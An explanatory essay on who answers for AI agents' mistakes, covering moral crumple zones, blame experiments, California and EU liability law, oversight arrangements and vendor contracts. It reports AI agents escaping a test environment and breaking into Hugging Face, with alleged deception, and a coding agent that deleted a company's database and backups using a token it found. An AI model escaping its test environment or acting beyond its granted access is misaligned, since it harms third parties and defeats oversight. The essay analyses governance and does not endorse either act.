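Matthias and Kiener can both be right about the same accident, because people may owe an explanation even when nobody deserves blame. Kiener suggests that a fair system of answerability would make blame unnecessary unless an inquiry found fault. The firm would still need a rule about who pays for the €48,000 loss, since an explanation wouldn't recover the money.

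Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water in one of the plant's cooling circuits. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup systems started. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Pipes that should have supplied more water could not, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

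Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed. The operators also could not see the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank remained full, they concluded that there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

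Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The President's commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", but it also criticised the plant's management and the design of its controls. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the coverage focused on them and neglected the people who had decided what the operators could see and do.

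The finance manager relied on a memo that reported a match, much as the operators relied on a tank that stayed full. Both sources were accurate but left out important information.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the public heard. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. The duplicate payment was discovered without publicity, which should help the manager. But unlike the technicians, she could have found the problem by searching the archive, so colleagues can say she should have looked.

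Elish chose a few well-known accidents and examined how the American press covered them. These cases show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. They also concern perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. But formal rules can have the same effect. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though autopilots now do much of the flying.

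### Blame in imagined cases

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, to test whether people blame a human more when the other member of the team is an AI. Participants read about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always a person, either the participant or someone else. The other was either a human colleague or an AI system. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake.

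Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person and 50 split it evenly.

| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants judged | Person's score with a human partner | Person's score with an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, their own | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| Falsified financial information, an employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
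| Filing error, an employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| Unaffordable loans, their own | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
| Discrimination, an employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
| Discrimination, their own | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

The person received more responsibility in every comparison when paired with an AI. The largest difference is 14 points in the paper's overview but 13 in its detailed results, and 13 also fits the other statistics it reports. The effect was not reliably larger for serious mistakes than for trivial ones.

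A higher score did not always mean that people took most of the responsibility. In the first row's comparison, participants paired with an AI still assigned slightly more than half of it to the AI. Answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI, which the averages don't show. In the study of falsified information and filing errors, for example, the standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI partner and between 11 and 15 with a human one.

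Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how freely each team member seems able to decide and act. People may see an AI as confined by its instructions and role, and so assume that the human had the real choice. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, participants rated the person as considerably more autonomous than the AI. Averaged over both mistakes, the AI raised the person's responsibility by 12 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them.

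Something else must explain the other 7 points. Even the 5 are uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have chosen ratings to justify their earlier answers. An experiment that varied how much freedom the AI had would be a better test. Two other explanations had less support. Participants paired with an AI did not feel a detectably greater threat to their self-worth, and although they thought an AI had less of a mind than a colleague, this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

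The studies have other limitations. All four asked people from an online panel about imagined mistakes in bank lending, and nobody stood to lose a job or a bonus. The researchers did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance (preregister them), although similar results in all four studies make a chance finding less likely. The scale also forced participants to divide responsibility between two team members. They could not blame the company that built the AI or the head of the department, so the results cannot show how much blame the manager would get if participants could blame any of the six parties to the invoice payment.

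### Less accountable before, more to blame after?

These findings seem to conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues, whose managers held themselves less accountable, and the AI more so, when a label presented the AI as an employee. That shift appeared only among managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts, and the evidence for it was weak. The two experiments also differ in nearly every respect that matters:

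| | Wiles and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | During a review exercise, before any harm | After an audit had found a harmful mistake |
| **Comparison** | An AI employee with an AI tool | An AI team-mate with a human one |
| **Measure** | Percentages of accountability, some of which went to other parties | One scale running between two team members |
| **Sample** | Managers in human resources and finance | An online panel |
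| **Task** | Finding errors in real documents | Reading about an imagined error |

The results can both be true, because a person could assign more responsibility to an AI employee than to an AI tool and still assign less to either than to a human colleague. In the subgroup that shifted, managers assigned about 42% of accountability to themselves and 27% to the AI employee. The manager's share of those two combined was about 61%, compared with 73% when the AI was labeled a tool. Managers therefore held themselves more accountable than the AI under either label.

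Perceived autonomy might explain both findings. Calling an AI an employee may make it seem freer to decide, and so more responsible, while comparing it with a real colleague makes it seem less free. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if an AI appeared to have been given broad authority. This is a hypothesis, since Wiles and colleagues' main results do not include a measure of how autonomous managers thought the AI was.

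Timing might matter instead. The label may change how responsible a manager feels while she works. But once the firm knows about a loss, her colleagues may look for someone who could have chosen differently, and they can more easily imagine her doing so than the agent. If so, the AI-employee label could make her check less without protecting her from blame later. Neither experiment tested this, because neither asked the same people about responsibility both before and after a mistake.

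### What the law settles

Courts may assign liability differently from how the public assigns blame. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the bill AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), describes the problem much as Matthias did: autonomous systems may behave in ways that developers and users cannot foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

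The statute bars one defense but does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the invoice firm sued its vendor in California, the vendor could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided alone to recommend payment. It could still argue that the IT team failed to connect the archive and that the manager failed to search it. The law thus rejects one version of the responsibility gap, but a vendor can still try to shift blame to the manager, who would then serve as a crumple zone.

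In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, without proof of fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

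Several of the directive's rules bear on the problems that Matthias, Kiener and Elish describe:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after its sale. A manufacturer therefore cannot treat learning as something outside the product.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. This avoids having to pursue everyone, and national law then governs how the companies divide the cost.
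- If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A careless operator therefore cannot absorb the manufacturer's liability, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the operator.

None of this would help the invoice firm, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as a duplicate payment. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes. The firm's claim against its vendor would depend mainly on their contract, which may well cap the vendor's liability. National employment law would determine whether the firm could recover anything from the manager.

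The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use AI but does not itself award compensation. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

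These duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. If an employer used a high-risk hiring system and gave a recruiter one minute to review each rejection, a regulator could ask whether the employer had provided the support that Article 26 requires. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether the recruiter is personally liable to a rejected applicant depends on other law.

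The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties in high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Employers should check the Act's current consolidated text before assuming that either timetable applies to their systems.

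### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case now before a California court raises these questions on a much larger scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person approved the attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July.

Several organisations have examined the attack, which Hugging Face detected and reported to OpenAI. OpenAI says it had not known about the attack until then. It says it has since published detailed technical reports and independent ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

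The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack, in which hundreds of agents acted together over roughly two and a half days, was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it also allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state argues that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, here meaning a danger to the public at large.

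Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and said it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

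The allegations leave little room for a responsibility gap. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its agents would attack this particular company, but California argues that it could foresee the kind of harm. If agents had already escaped and OpenAI missed the signs, it would have needed only to notice their behaviour, not to predict it. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejected the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference.

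The court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true or whether testing dangerous models in this way amounts to a public nuisance. If OpenAI argued that its agents had acted autonomously, the court might also have to decide whether section 1714.46 bars that defense in a suit the state brings on the public's behalf. OpenAI could still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, because the section expressly allows defendants to present evidence about foreseeability. The complaint's title lists penalties and court orders but no damages for Hugging Face, so who bears that company's losses may depend on a separate claim or a settlement.

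The suit also does not identify who inside OpenAI was responsible. It names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", a placeholder for defendants the state may identify later. For now, California is holding the organisation as a whole to account, one of the responses Bovens describes to the problem of many hands. A judgment against the company might not establish who chose the test environment or who should have noticed the earlier escapes.

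No individual seems to have become a moral crumple zone for the attack, at least in the state's account. This may be partly because nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one, so there was no obvious operator to blame. At the invoice firm, by contrast, a manager signs every payment. If she lacks the time or information to check them, her signature may do more to make her the person blamed for a mistake than to prevent it.

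## Which oversight arrangements keep accountability clear?

The manager's signature would be worth more if the firm first made sure that she could notice a mistake and act on it. On Bovens's definition of accountability, someone else must also be able to ask her for an explanation afterwards. Together with the distinction between formal and real authority, this suggests five tests for a person who is to answer for an AI agent:

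- She can learn what the agent did, including which checks it left out.
- She can stop the agent or change how it works.
- She has the time and skill to do so.
- Others can identify her from the record.
- Someone will ask her to explain, and her answer may have consequences.

The manager who approved the duplicate payment did badly on the tests that concern control (information, authority and time), but her signature identified her and the head of finance could question her. That is how a person becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The IT team, by contrast, could have connected the archive, but no record named anyone there as responsible for doing so, and nobody was going to ask why it hadn't been done. No single person passed all five tests, though the firm's staff might have passed them between them.

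People may have to accept slightly worse work to learn what the agent did. Liu suggests that in law or engineering, an answer that includes its evidence may be more useful than a somewhat better one that nobody can trace.

A label such as "human in the loop" doesn't show whether anyone passes these tests. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) describe a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. All of them were nominally in the loop, but they worked with the AI in three very different ways, which the researchers called cyborg, centaur and self-automator. The researchers didn't examine who answered for the result.

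"Human control" is just as vague. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed 698 discussion threads from the first week of two Reddit communities. In one, people who ran their own agents used the phrase mainly for permissions, limits and ways to undo mistakes. In the other, which discussed a social network for agents, people were concerned about whether to trust what agents wrote and who was responsible for it. One analyst sorted the topics into themes, so the exact proportions matter less than the contrast between the communities. A policy that promises human control could mean a spending limit to one department and a label on AI-written text to another.

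### How the arrangements do on the five tests

The results below are what a firm should expect if it sets up an arrangement and adds nothing else.

| Arrangement, and who would answer | Learns what the agent did | Can stop or change it | Has time and skill | Identifiable | Will have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action: the approver | Only what each request contains | Can stop each action, but not change the agent | Rarely, at high volume | Yes | Usually only after a loss |
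| Approval of selected actions: the approver | In more depth, but only for those actions | As above, for those actions | More likely | Not for the other actions | Usually only after a loss |
| Live monitoring: the person watching | If she can read as fast as the agent works | Can stop it, perhaps too late | Her attention fades | If the firm logs shifts | Only if someone looks into missed warnings |
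| Audit afterwards: the auditor | In the most detail | Can only recommend changes | Yes | Yes, but she did not make the decision | She asks the questions |
| One named owner: the owner | If the firm sends her reports | If the firm gives her authority | If the firm frees her time | Yes | If someone has the job of asking |
| Shared ownership: several people | Each learns a part | Often only by agreement | Perhaps, between them | Only as a group | Each can point to the others |
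| Successive reviewers: each reviewer | Both see the same memo | Either can refuse | Each has a full workload | Yes, both | Each can cite the other's approval |
| AI safety lead under a human owner: the owner | Through the lead's reports | If she can overrule the lead | Needs less time, but enough skill to question the lead | Yes | Yes, on the lead's behalf |

No arrangement passes every test by itself. Naming an owner mainly identifies who is accountable, and the firm has to supply whatever else accountability requires. An auditor is in the position of Bovens's forum, which asks the questions, so someone else has to answer them. An AI safety lead can change other agents' work but cannot face consequences, so it needs a human owner.

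Firms should probably combine arrangements. One person could own the agent, managers could approve its riskier payments, and an auditor could examine a sample of the others. The owner should not choose the sample, because she would have a stake in the results.

The predictions in the next table draw on the research about checking and shared responsibility. The hours are invented and based on the finance department making 2,000 payments a month.

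| Arrangement | Prediction and mechanism | Hours a month | Sign that it is failing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Checks become shallow, because there are too many and the agent is usually right | 67 | Managers approve planted errors | Tested with people in part: recruiters spent less time on each case when the AI was more accurate |
| Approval of selected actions | Managers catch more of the errors they see and none of the others, because they spend their time on fewer cases | 27 | Audits find serious errors among payments that nobody approved | Extrapolated from a few experiments that divided cases between people and AI |
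| Live monitoring | The watcher catches dramatic failures and misses quiet ones, because attention fades | 160, for one person watching all day | Stops come after the damage, or late in a shift she makes none | Extrapolated from people watching a dial |
| Audit afterwards | Approvers take more care, because someone may examine their own work | 20, for 150 payments | Audits repeat the same finding and nobody has to respond | Extrapolated from effort on other shared tasks |
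| One named owner | Gaps between departments close sooner, because one person cannot assume that they are someone else's job | 10, plus any checks | The owner learns of failures from others, or cannot get a change made | Extrapolated |
| Shared ownership | Each owner does less, because the others could act | Up to 30 for three owners | A known problem stays open while each owner waits | Extrapolated from people on other tasks; also tested among AI agents |
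| Successive reviewers | Two checks catch less than their separate catch rates imply, because each reviewer relies on the other and both see the same evidence | 133, if both check everything | The later reviewer almost never disagrees | Tested with people who inspected circuit boards after a robot; extrapolated to two people |
| AI safety lead under a human owner | More failures of the whole system come to light, but the owner may start to rely on the lead | 10, plus computing | The owner never overrules the lead or tests it | The lead was tested only among AI agents; the human owner is extrapolated |

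Each experiment behind the last column tested part of a prediction. None assigned offices to different arrangements and then measured whether an investigator could establish who was accountable.

The safety-lead experiment offers the closest support for the prediction about a single owner, since naming one agent often worked better than making all eight responsible. The Claude agents had no careers to protect, so a single responsible party may help even without the threat of consequences. A person would face consequences, which could make her more careful but could also lead her to hide mistakes. The experiment did not address whether that would happen.

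### Approving every payment or only the riskiest

Approving every payment leaves less time for each check than approving a selection, although it looks safer. Suppose the agent recommends all 2,000 payments and 40 of them are wrong. Thirty have a visible error, such as an amount that doesn't match the invoice, and cost the firm €500 each on average. The other ten are duplicates, which only a search of the archive can reveal, and cost €5,000 each.

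Approving every payment at 2 minutes each takes managers about 67 hours a month. Suppose they catch 60% of the visible errors this way. They catch none of the duplicates, because two minutes leaves no time to check the archive.

Approving only the riskiest 200 at 8 minutes each takes about 27 hours. Assume that the memo now links to the supplier's past payments, so eight minutes is long enough to search them, and that a check of this kind catches 90% of both kinds of error. How much it saves then depends on how many errors are among the 200:

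| What managers approve | Visible errors caught, of 30 | Duplicates caught, of 10 | Loss prevented | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 payments | 18 | 0 | €9,000 | 67 |
| 200 that include 20 visible errors and all 10 duplicates | 18 | 9 | €54,000 | 27 |
| 200 that include 20 visible errors and no duplicates | 18 | 0 | €9,000 | 27 |
| 200 chosen at random, on average | 2.7 | 0.9 | €5,850 | 27 |

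If the 200 payments include *v* visible errors and *d* duplicates, the selective check prevents 0.9 × (500*v* + 5,000*d*) euros of loss. This exceeds €9,000 when

*v* + 10*d* > 20.

Two duplicates and one visible error are therefore enough. Without duplicates, the batch would need more than 20 visible errors, although a firm that values the 40 hours saved might accept fewer. The firm can't work this out from the total error rate, because it has to know how many errors of each kind its ranking puts into the batch, what each kind costs and how well managers catch them.

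A ranking based on the agent's own confidence would probably leave out the duplicates, because the agent was confident after finding a matching order. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes a matrix that divides decisions between people and AI by ambiguity and risk. A duplicate is risky for the firm but looks unambiguous to an agent that cannot read the archive. Whoever ranks the payments needs information the agent lacks. Ranking by amount would at least have sent the €48,000 invoice to a manager with time to check it.

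A random audit can catch errors that the ranking misses. Checking 150 of the 1,800 unapproved payments each month, at 8 minutes each, would take 20 hours. If all ten duplicates were among the 1,800, the auditor would have about a 54% chance of catching at least one in the first month and a 90% chance within three months. Adding the 27 hours of approvals and 10 hours for a named owner brings the total to 57 hours, which is still less than approving every payment would take.

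The firm could lose up to €50,000 a month for three months, so it should test the ranking before relying on it. It could search a year of archived payments for duplicates and count how many the ranking would have put in the riskiest tenth. This test works only for errors that somebody can recognise afterwards.

### How Singapore's framework compares

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. The framework collects what companies and public agencies regard as good practice, so its agreement with a prediction is informed opinion rather than a test.

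IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own limits. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, which would seem to require a manager to approve all 2,000, though it also describes a lighter arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. Each firm has to choose that amount itself, and a limit of €10,000, for example, would let every duplicate of a small invoice through without approval.

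IMDA advises keeping requests for approval short and clear, with useful additions such as a confidence score. The manager's memo was already short, and a high confidence score could have made her less likely to wonder what the memo left out.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But both figures can mislead. A perfect reviewer of the 2,000 payments would refuse the 40 wrong ones, an override rate of 2%. A manager who caught 18 visible errors, missed every duplicate and wrongly refused 1% of the correct payments would refuse about 38, a nearly identical rate of 1.9%. Slower responses don't guarantee careful checking either, since the people who missed defects after the robot inspected the circuit boards had not hurried.

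Another suggestion is to look for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. But if only one manager searched the archive, she would take longer and refuse more payments than her colleagues, so she would be the outlier. Planted errors are a better test because the firm knows the right answer in advance.

The companies in IMDA's case studies deal with the limits of human attention in different ways. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files freely but must ask before editing them, and that consent expires when the session ends. Consent to a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, can last for the whole project. This spares developers many repeated requests, but the record then shows who approved a type of command, perhaps months earlier, and nobody may have checked its latest use. Tencent partly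 addresses this by asking again when a command looks suspicious.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to recognise its agents' particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread unconventional careers. The invoice firm could likewise teach managers that an invoice matching an order may already have been paid. This is more useful than a general warning to be careful, because it tells them what to check.

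IMDA is less specific about ownership than the predictions here. Its example divides responsibilities inside an organisation among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Under this division, it could be unclear who is responsible for the archive. The product team would want the agent to detect duplicates, while the cybersecurity team would want it to read as little as possible, and each might wait for the other to act. PwC Singapore's arrangement is clearer because it has a use case owner, but a separate unit designs the application and handles changes to the model. The owner passes the test of being able to change the agent only if she can require that unit to act, and IMDA does not say in its account of the case whether she can.

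Some of the framework's advice would help any owner. If the person who approves an agent's actions is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. This could make a payment late, but it stops the agent from proceeding without a recorded decision because a manager is on holiday. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that approvers give written reasons. They would then have to justify the action before anything had gone wrong, when their reasoning could still change the outcome.

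### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

According to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, speakers at the 2026 MIT Sloan CIO Symposium called for clear "decision ownership" in systems that use agents. But naming an owner also gives people someone to blame. *When Agent Accountability Lands on Managers* (2026) warns that employers, regulators and courts may treat the last human approver as "the place where discretion entered the system". The vendor and the head of finance might have made the choices that mattered, but those choices are harder to see than the approver's signature.

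MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* recommends that leaders build "shared narratives instead of assigning blame". Its example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, after which people could not agree whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company's leaders or the regulators were to blame. A shared account may well be more accurate than one that blames only the driver. But the lack of agreement did not protect the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. If nobody has agreed in advance who is responsible for what, the person nearest the accident may end up being held responsible.

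The better reply to the objection is to assign ownership only to people who have the means to exercise it. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* argues that overseers need time, authority and enough understanding to stop an AI system. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, calls a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI "accountability theater". Both are opinion pieces, but they agree with the tests that concern control.

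For the invoice agent, these conditions could mean that the owner gets a list of the records the agent can and cannot read, can suspend the agent, and can order the IT team to change its access. She would have ten hours a month for the work. If she asked for access to the archive and the head of finance refused, the firm would record the refusal, and he would answer for any resulting duplicates. If the firm would not give her these powers, she could decline the role, and the firm should then name someone senior enough to have them already, most likely the head of finance.

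Even a well-equipped owner could not vouch for every payment. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that there can be so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Signing off on 2,000 payments she never saw would not make the owner meaningfully accountable for them. She can still answer for her own decisions: whether to run the agent at that volume, which payments need approval, and what she did when an audit found errors. If the agent handles more payments than her checks can support, she should reduce the volume or give the agent less freedom to act.

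Giving the human more authority may not protect her from unfair blame. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people blame an AI's human team-mate more than the AI because she seems freer to decide. If so, an owner with the power to suspend the agent might attract more blame than a clerk without it, though the researchers did not vary the human's authority. That blame would at least better match what the owner could have prevented.

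Leaving an agent without an owner makes it easier to blame the agent itself when something fails. AIhub published a warning that explaining a failure by calling a system "autonomous" diverts attention from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it. Blaming the nearest manager also diverts attention from them. To avoid both mistakes, an inquiry has to start with the owner's account and use it to trace the decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

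### What a vendor contract has to settle

A vendor benefits from saying that the customer is in charge. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on observation of coding agents in a biology lab, criticises OpenAI for telling users of a ChatGPT agent that they are "always in control". OpenAI pointed out that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it. Those features help users stop the agent, but they don't let users see or change how the vendor built it.

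*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an accident involving four companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software platform for car rental businesses. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

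Each company probably controlled a different safeguard. Anthropic could influence how readily the model took drastic steps, Cursor could decide which commands needed consent, Railway could limit what a token allowed, and PocketOS could keep tokens out of the agent's reach. An owner at PocketOS could have changed only the last directly, and would have depended on product settings or contract requirements for the others.

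The invoice firm's contract should therefore give its owner what she needs from the vendor:

- The vendor must tell her which records the agent's checks depend on, and warn her before the model or the matching rules change.
- She can suspend the agent without the vendor's consent, and the vendor must restore an earlier version within an agreed time.
- The vendor must keep logs for an agreed period and hand them over on request. They should show which version of the agent acted, which records it used, and who approved the action.
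- Each company must name one person with authority to act on a problem, and a deputy.
- After a failure, the vendor must explain it in writing by a deadline, and obtain an explanation from its own suppliers if the cause lies with them.
- The contract must specify who pays for which losses, and up to what limit.

The requirement about dependencies would have mattered most for the duplicate payment. The limit on losses matters more than it may seem at signing. If the vendor accepted responsibility for duplicates but capped its liability at a year's fees, €20,000, the firm would still lose €28,000 of the €48,000 unless the supplier returned the money.

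IMDA similarly advises firms to settle obligations on security, performance and data protection in their contracts. It suggests asking vendors for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools it uses. It also says the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. A contract can give the firm money or information, but the firm must still explain the agent's actions to suppliers and auditors.

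A medium-sized firm will rarely get these terms from the developer of the underlying model. It can ask the vendor to pass on the developer's notices and to test each new model version on old invoices before switching to it. If a vendor refuses, IMDA recommends considering an alternative or narrowing what the agent may do. The invoice firm could let the agent draft payments but have the bank release them only when a manager approves them from their own login. The agent could still recommend paying an invoice twice, but it could not send the money, even if it found an access token in a forgotten file.
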